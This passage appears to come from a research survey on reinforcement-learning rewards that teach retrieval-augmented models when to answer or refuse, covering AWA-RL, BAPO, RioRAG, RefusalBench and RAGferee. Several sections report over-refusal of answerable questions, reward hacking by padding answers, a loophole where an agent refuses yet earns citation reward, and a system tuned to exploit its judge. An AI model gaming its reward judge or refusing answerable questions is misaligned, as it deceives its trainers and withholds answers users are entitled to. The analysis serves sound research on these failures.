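| 0.2 | 24.5% | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
| 0.125 | 19% | 54.5% | 12.5% | 62.8% | 48.7% | 10.4% | 53.7% |
| 0 | 0% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |

With the supervised start and γ = 0.2, AWA-RL reached 66.2% precision and 52.9% accuracy. When refusals earned no reward, precision was 55.9% and accuracy was 55.2%. Per hundred questions, the model trained with AWA-RL gave about 16 fewer wrong answers and 2 fewer right ones than the model trained without a refusal reward. A fixed refusal reward of 0.2 led to about as many wrong answers as AWA-RL but 4 fewer right ones.

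No AWA-RL run collapsed, even without the supervised start. But at γ = 1 without the supervised start, the refusals were no better than random. AWA-RL refused 36.0% of the questions in that run and got 32.2% right. The corresponding model with no refusal reward got 49.3% right, and withholding its answers at random until it also refused 36.0% would have left about 32% right.

The loss of accuracy at γ = 0.2 came entirely from 2Wiki, where accuracy fell from 59.1% to 50.8%. Accuracy rose slightly on the other two datasets. Musique was the hardest dataset for the model, much harder than 2Wiki, yet the model refused only 13.7% of Musique questions, compared with 34.1% of 2Wiki questions. On Musique, 46.8% of its replies were still wrong.

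Zhang and colleagues choose γ = 0.2 because it gives the highest harmonic mean of accuracy and precision, 58.5%. This mean is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions, with each refusal counted as half a question. At 58.5%, answering one more question instead of refusing it raises the expected score if the chance of being right exceeds about 29%. The measure therefore favors a low threshold for answering. Someone who needs reliable answers might prefer γ = 1, which gives 73.8% precision.

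The paper reports no repeated runs. Two baselines give a rough idea of the variation between runs, since training with no unanswerable questions and training with a refusal reward of 0 should be equivalent. Their accuracies differ by 2.1 points without the supervised start and by 0.8 points with it, and these differences are due to chance unless the runs differed in some other way. The 2.3-point loss from AWA-RL could therefore be mostly chance, but the 10-point gain in precision is much larger.

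### An AI judge and a reward for citations

These rewards are only partly checkable by a fixed rule. One copy of gpt-oss-120b judges whether the answer means the same as a reference answer, and another rates the citations. The second judge receives a list of the facts needed to answer the question and counts how many of them the cited passages contain. It also rates how many citations are redundant or irrelevant. GRPO then uses the sum

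2 × outcome + 3 × coverage − redundancy

after normalizing each part separately within the group. The outcome is the reward for a right answer, a wrong answer or a refusal. Coverage is the share of the needed facts found in the cited passages.

Coverage gives the agent feedback on its searches even when its answer is wrong. The citation judge does not receive the agent's answer, so an agent that refuses can earn full coverage by citing the right passages. The citation reward therefore discourages refusing without searching, but it does not favor answering or refusing once the agent has chosen its citations. An agent can cite passages containing the answer, refuse anyway and still earn the largest part of the reward. Zhang and colleagues did not test AWA-RL without the citation reward.

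The outcome reward does not depend on the evidence either, so a right answer from memory earns the full reward. Yang and colleagues instead give a right answer 1 if the agent retrieved the passage that states it and 0.25 if not, while a wrong answer loses 0.1 and a refusal earns 0. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing when the probability of being right is above 9% with the passage, or above 29% without it. In a single run, raising the reward for right answers without the passage from 0.25 to 1 left the refusal rate on questions with missing evidence at 39.6%, so the lower reward may have had little effect on refusal.

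### Does training ability first do harm?

Zhang and colleagues argue that training a model to abstain after training its ability often severely damages its searching and reasoning. Their experiments do not test this, because none of their baselines trains an agent by reinforcement learning to answer and then trains it to refuse. Their best results also come from a model that first learned to search from successful examples and then received a refusal reward.

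Liu and colleagues tested the order more directly. Their method, BAPO, trains with GRPO and gives a refusal a reward of 0.5 if no sampled reply to the question is right. At first, this reward applies only when refusals fall below 5% of replies, so that there are still some to reinforce. Once the validation score stops improving, the reward is switched on, except for questions on which the model still gives many different answers. The table shows averages over four datasets for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

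| Training | Accuracy | Refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BAPO | 44.8% | 16.8% | 52.8% |
| Reward stays on when answers vary | 43.3% | 20.4% | 52.0% |
| Reward also on from the start | 37.8% | 35.2% | 56.0% |

Delaying the refusal reward accounts for 5.5 points of the 7-point accuracy gap between the first and last rows, so the delay prevented much of the loss that an early refusal reward caused. Learning to answer first did no noticeable harm, since BAPO was almost as accurate as GRPO without a refusal reward (45.1%).

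BAPO keeps rewarding correct answers after it starts rewarding refusals. A second stage that trained only refusal might still cause the damage that Zhang and colleagues describe. Nobody has compared AWA-RL with a delayed refusal reward on the same model and questions.

### Limits of the success estimate

Estimating p requires the model to attempt every training question before AWA-RL begins, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation. The estimate also becomes outdated during training. If a model improves from 25% to 60% on a question, refusing it still earns 0.75 at γ = 1, before the correction, while answering earns 0.6 on average. The correction does not solve this because it depends on the refusal rate of the whole batch, not progress on individual questions.

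Pan and colleagues found another problem with rewards of this kind. They gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 − 2p for a refusal. This is AWA-RL's reward at γ = 1 on a different scale, without the correction. On a hard question, the higher refusal reward raises the group's mean reward, which lowers the advantage of right answers. Accuracy was 0.76% lower than with the fixed ternary reward, though a difference that small could be chance.

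AWA-RL's main experiments cover only Qwen2.5-7B, and an outside test did not reproduce its refusals. Yang and colleagues gave the released model questions whose evidence they had removed. It refused none of them with a limit of four searches and 0.5% with a limit of eight. On one of their two test sets, 59.6% of attempts under the four-search limit ended when the model requested a fifth search. The model had trained with up to 20 turns, so the limits may have ended many attempts before it would have refused.

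That does not explain why it also refused only about 1% or less of ordinary questions, compared with 19.2% in Zhang and colleagues' tests at γ = 0.2. Yang and colleagues' method of detecting refusals might be responsible. Their examples of phrases that count as a refusal do not include "not enough information", the reply specified in AWA-RL's prompt. If their program missed it, some refusals would have counted as wrong answers.

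## Long answers, flawed documents and the limits of the checks

Most of the rewards described so far depend on a short reference answer and a label saying whether the documents contain it. A paragraph on why burns blister can be worded correctly in many ways, so string matching can't score it. The label covers only missing information, but real documents may also contradict each other or be ambiguous. Researchers have handled both problems by having language models do more of the scoring.

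### RioRAG: a checklist drawn from the sources

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, score a long answer by how many points from its sources it covers. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) traces this kind of scoring to the 2003 question-answering track of TREC, a series of search-engine evaluations, which called the essential facts "nuggets". Wang and colleagues' method, RioRAG, turns nuggets into a reward:

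1. A language model reads each retrieved web page separately and lists the points relevant to the question, one sentence each, using only that page.
2. It merges the lists into one checklist, dropping irrelevant points and exact duplicates. If sources conflict, it writes a point saying that they disagree.
3. It scores the answer by how well it covers the checklist.
4. A program lowers the score if the answer is longer than a set limit.

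For a coverage score s and an answer of length l, the reward is s up to the limit l₀. Beyond the limit it is

r = s × exp(−k((l − l₀)/τ)ᵐ)

where k and m control how steeply the penalty grows and τ scales the excess length.

Suppose the question is why the Eiffel Tower still stands, although its permit was for only twenty years. The checklist might have four points: the permit's length, Gustave Eiffel's promotion of scientific experiments on the tower, the army's use of it for radio, and the city's renewal of the permit in 1910. If s is the share of points covered, a short answer with three of them gets a reward of 0.75. With invented settings of l₀ = 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), τ = 4,000, k = 5 and m = 2, an answer with all four points gets 0.82 at 1,800 tokens but only 0.45 at 2,600. Compared with the short answer, adding the fourth point therefore raises the reward if the answer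 runs 800 tokens over the limit, but lowers it if the answer runs 1,600 over.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on 10,000 ELI5 questions and ignored the reference answers, which they considered too brief. They tested the models on LongFact, whose questions cover 38 subjects. In the table, fact recall is the percentage of reference facts that the answer contains, and density is the number of facts relative to the answer's length. The supervised row shows the better of two baselines.

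| Training | Fact recall | Density |
|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary RAG | 49.6 | 53.5 |
| Supervised | 63.2 | 119.7 |
| DPO | 62.8 | 102.7 |
| RioRAG | 72.8 | 138.8 |
| RioRAG without the length penalty | 56.2 | 91.3 |
| Checklist made from whole pages, without extracting points first | 37.0 | 77.3 |
| Judge rates quality directly, without the informativeness reward | 39.5 | 90.8 |

RioRAG beat the best supervised baseline by almost ten points of recall. LongFact's reference facts do not come from the training checklists, so the gain is not just a higher score on the training reward. The systems in the last two rows had lower recall than ordinary RAG, so using a language model's judgement as a reward helped only when the model had a well-made list of points to look for.

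On a second benchmark, RAGChecker, RioRAG had a recall of 66.3, against 62.6 for the best supervised baseline. The other RAGChecker figures are less reliable. Every fact in an answer is supported by the documents, unsupported but correct, or unsupported and incorrect, so these three shares should add up to 100%, but for RioRAG they add up to 84.1%. Two baselines also have five identical scores, which looks like a copying error.

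As described, the reward penalizes a false statement outside the checklist only for its length. If no page is relevant, the checklist is empty, and nothing in the method rewards the model for saying so.

### Padding and repetition

Without the length penalty, answers kept getting longer during training while the reward stayed in a narrow range. Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking and report that the longer answers contained redundant expressions. But exploiting the judge should have raised the reward, and the flat reward suggests that the extra length did little to increase it.

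The 17-point drop in fact recall without the penalty is harder to explain. Padding alone would lower density but not recall, so the longer answers also left out facts that RioRAG's answers included. With the penalty, answers first grew past the limit, then got shorter while the reward kept rising.

A checklist gives some protection against repetition, because a point stated twice counts only once. It doesn't discourage repetition in answers below the length limit, and it can't stop a judge from giving credit for a vague sentence that seems to cover several points. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how far such scoring can mislead by modifying a nugget-based RAG system to write for its judge. The system achieved nearly perfect scores when it had access to the judge's prompt or the reference nuggets, or could predict them. In reinforcement learning, the model never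 sees the checklist, but it can learn what the judge rewards from thousands of scores.

### RefusalBench: refusing for the right reason

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model notices flaws in its documents and can name them. It starts with questions that leading models answer correctly, then alters the question or the documents to introduce one of six flaws.

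| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Bat" could mean the animal or the sports equipment |
| Contradiction | Revenue is given as both $10 million and $12 million |
| Missing information | The text does not name the chief executive |
| False premise | The question asks about a "Mars division" that does not exist |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, but the text gives two people's salaries |
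| Opinion from facts | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, but the text gives only their dimensions |

Each flaw has three levels of severity. At the lowest level, a careful reader can still answer, so the model should too. At the other two, it should refuse and give the correct reason code. In the Eiffel Tower example, a second document might say that the organizers had once planned to open on a different day, which is easy to reconcile with the first document. If it said that the tower had actually opened on that other day, the model should report a contradiction.

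Four language models generated the test items by following 176 instructions for introducing flaws. All four then checked every item, including their own, and an item had to pass all four checks. This produced 1,600 items with a single source passage and 1,506 with ten passages. An expert reviewed 180 items from each set and accepted 93.1% of the single-passage items and 88.3% of the ten-passage items. The four-way check is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because one checker, Amazon's Nova-Pro, approved virtually everything in the ten-passage set.

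### Detecting a flaw and naming it

Refusal accuracy in RefusalBench is the share of unanswerable items that a model refuses for the right reason. On the single-passage set, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 73.0%. On the ten-passage set, DeepSeek-R1 was best with 47.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet dropped to 36.1%.

A model that scores below 50% may still have refused some of the remaining questions, but for the wrong reason. Nova-Premier scored 27.9% on the ten-passage set but refused 46.3% of the unanswerable items, so it gave the right reason in about six of every ten refusals. On the single-passage set, GPT-4o refused 95.7% of the unanswerable items but named the right flaw in only 54.1% of those refusals. It also refused 62.8% of the answerable items, but those all contain a mild flaw, so this rate does not show how often GPT-4o refuses ordinary questions.

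Models often chose "missing information" when something else was wrong. Accuracy on items with missing information was 76% to 98% on the single-passage set, while no model exceeded 31.1% on items with the wrong level of detail. Trust-Align, OCC-RAG, GRACE and RSRR all create unanswerable questions by removing evidence, so they train models on the flaw that models already recognize best.

Training on the usual labels can even teach a model to ignore contradictions. If one document says that the tower opened on 15 May 1889 and another says 6 May, the question still counts as answerable under Song and colleagues' definition, and a refusal that points out the conflict counts as over-refusal. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) instead gives credit only if the reply says that the sources conflict, not if it merely says there is insufficient information. A reader who knows that the sources conflict can check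 which is right, whereas "insufficient information" suggests looking for more documents.

### How current models compare

Muhamed and colleagues presented RefusalBench at the computational-linguistics conference EACL in March 2026, but they tested models from mid-2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude 4 Opus and older open models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. The scores therefore don't show what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

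More recent studies use different tests, mostly on models from 2025. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 noticed every contradiction in its test, while many other models relied on a single source. But Claude also refused 25.9% of answerable questions, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Less but Sufficient* (November 2026) gave models lists of facts about how people or things are related. On a set of family relations, reasoning models including GPT-5 reported 57% to 97% of the contradictions, depending on the model and kind of contradiction, with false alarms in at most 6.4% of cases. On another set they reported only 47% to 60%. These models can detect many contradictions without frequent false alarms, but the facts came as short lists, which are easier to compare than ten web pages.

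Commercial systems also differ widely in how readily they refuse. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), from August, tested three of them on planted questions whose answers were not in their document collections. Google's Gemini system answered in 53 of its 54 trials, OpenAI's in 12 of 54 and CustomGPT.ai's in 9 of 54. The difference may come from the developers' instructions and settings as much as from the models.

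### Does training improve this ability?

Muhamed and colleagues conclude that models can learn this kind of refusal. Their evidence comes from comparing the open OLMo-2 models before and after DPO. DPO improved refusal accuracy at every size, by a factor of 3.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Answer accuracy also rose at every size except 7 billion, so some of that model's gain in refusal accuracy may reflect a general shift toward refusing. Even after DPO, refusal accuracy was only 5.1% to 19.3% on the single-passage set.

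Muhamed and colleagues did not train any model on flawed documents or use reinforcement learning. The OLMo results show that general preference training helps a little, but not how much targeted training would help. RefusalBench would suit targeted training because a program can check a refusal code as easily as a fixed apology, and the generator can keep producing new items. They warn that a model trained this way might learn to recognize the patterns of the 176 instructions instead of the flaws themselves.

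They also conclude that neither larger models nor longer reasoning improves refusal, but their results only partly support this. Refusal accuracy in the Llama family more than tripled between 8 and 70 billion parameters, and it rose with size in OLMo too. Only the Qwen models stayed below 17% at every size. The finding about reasoning comes from one model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which improved by less than a percentage point with up to 4,096 more reasoning tokens.

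### RAGferee: training a judge

Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025), in *RAGferee*, trained reward models to judge grounded answers and refusals. The judge reads the question, the documents and a reply, and gives the reply a score. As in GopherCite, it learns from pairs of a better and a worse reply, but a language model, DeepSeek-V3, supplies the labels in place of human raters. If the better reply scores u and the worse one v, the predicted chance that the first is better is

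1 / (1 + e^(v − u))

Training raises this probability. Scores of 2 and 1 give 73%, and equal scores give 50%.

Coman and colleagues built 5,000 pairs of replies from MS MARCO, a set of search questions, and trained on 4,000 of them. When the question is answerable, the better reply is relevant and supported by the documents, and the worse one fails on at least one of these criteria. When it is unanswerable, the better reply refuses and the worse one tries to answer. Only a tenth of the pairs have unanswerable questions. To avoid easy cases, the researchers chose unanswerable questions that have related passages but lack a passage needed for the answer.

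ContextualJudgeBench is a benchmark of 2,000 pairs of replies. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge scored the better reply higher. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Prefers a good answer to a refusal | Prefers a correct refusal to an answer | Faithfulness | Conciseness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B | 92.8 | 8.0 | 72.8 | 52.5 | 59.4 |
| Skywork 27B | 88.8 | 23.2 | 76.8 | 43.5 | 59.7 |
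| RAGferee 12B | 92.0 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 86.3 | 74.5 |
| RAGferee 24B | 92.4 | 81.6 | 87.2 | 76.5 | 75.2 |

(The faithfulness and conciseness columns are for questions only, while the overall score also covers completeness and summaries.)

The Skywork judges were trained on 80,000 general preference pairs. The smaller one favored an answer over a correct refusal 92% of the time, so a model trained on its scores alone would learn to answer when it should refuse. Rajapakse and de Rijke used an 8-billion-parameter judge from the same family for part of RSRR's reward, and only the correctness reward counteracted this preference. RAGferee's advantage depends on the documents. When Coman and colleagues trained the 24-billion-parameter judge without them, its overall score fell to 56.9.

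RAGferee did worse than the general judges on another benchmark, RAG-RewardBench, where its 24-billion-parameter model scored 61.5 and Skywork 27B scored 74.1. Removing the documents from the test raised RAGferee's score to 67.9 and lowered Skywork's only to 70.0. Coman and colleagues infer that the benchmark mostly measures general writing preferences. Another possible explanation is that RAGferee does poorly on tasks its training pairs did not specifically target, such as judging fine-grained citations and conflicting sources.

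### Learned judges and fixed checks as rewards

A learned judge can score things that a fixed rule can't, such as whether a refusal in the model's own words is reasonable or whether a long answer leaves out something important. It can also distinguish between replies that pass the same test. If all eight answers in a group are right, an exact-match reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from, but a judge will usually score each one differently. Those differences help only if they reflect quality, because GRPO's rescaling can turn even tiny, random differences into full-sized advantages.

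A fixed rule is also more consistent, because it always gives the same verdict on the same text. A judge like RAGferee normally does too, since it computes a score without generating text. A judge that compares two replies in writing can change its verdict when their order changes, so ContextualJudgeBench counts a verdict as correct only if the judge chooses the better reply in both orders. Under that rule, OpenAI's o1 scored 15.3% when judging the conciseness of answers to questions, below the 25% expected from guessing.

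Different judges may also disagree. Muhamed and colleagues compared pairs of their four checking models on the single-passage items and found values of Cohen's kappa from 0.061 to 0.442, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa tends to be low when nearly every item passes, so it exaggerates the disagreement. By contrast, each of the three judge models in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* differed from the final verdict at most 0.6% of the time. Judges seem to agree much more on whether a factual answer is right than on whether a test item is well made.

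Developers can usually anticipate the tricks that exploit fixed checks, such as listing several candidates or copying a passage, and block each one with another rule. The weaknesses of a learned judge are harder to find in advance, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for finding them. RAGferee's accuracy on prepared pairs is weak evidence of how well it would resist such exploitation, because a model in training can produce replies unlike any in those pairs. Coman and colleagues did not use RAGferee to train a model, and they leave that test to later work. They also did not compare DeepSeek-V3's labels with human judgements, so RAGferee may have inherited DeepSeek-V3's errors.

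A learned judge is probably safest when it scores only what a rule cannot, and a fixed check scores the rest. Xu and colleagues combined the two this way, with exact match as the main reward.

### Supported, true and used

A sentence can pass a citation check even if the passage it cites is false, because the check only tests whether the passage supports the sentence. GopherCite's answer that Red Bull gives you wings is an example. RAGChecker tests support and truth separately by checking each fact in an answer against both the documents and the reference answer.

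| | The documents support it | The documents do not support it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Grounded and correct | Correct from memory |
| Incorrect | Error copied from a source | Invented error |

A citation check separates the two columns and exact match separates the two rows, so rewarding both favors the top-left cell, provided the reference answers are right. RioRAG's checklist comes only from the retrieved pages, so it rewards a model for repeating the pages' mistakes.

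A citation is weak evidence that an answer is right. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* reports that CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers to 3,000 ordinary questions, and 98% of them cited sources. Gemini gave 70, all with retrieved passages attached. The study recorded only whether citations or passages were present, so some of these wrong answers might have failed a citation check, while others may have repeated what a source said.

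A citation check also doesn't show that the model used the passage. A model could write from memory that the tower opened on 15 May 1889, then find a document to cite, and the result would be identical to an answer taken from the document. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages for 400 questions from each of three datasets and counted how often two search agents still answered correctly. The published averages imply rates of about 9% and 11%. Those answers came from memory, inference or another passage that contained the answer.

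Removing a passage is also a limited test. If the answer disappears, the model probably needed the passage, but if the answer stays the same, the model may still have relied on the passage when it was there. Changing the date in the document, as ConFiQA does with well-known facts, would be more informative, because a model that follows the document should then give the new date.
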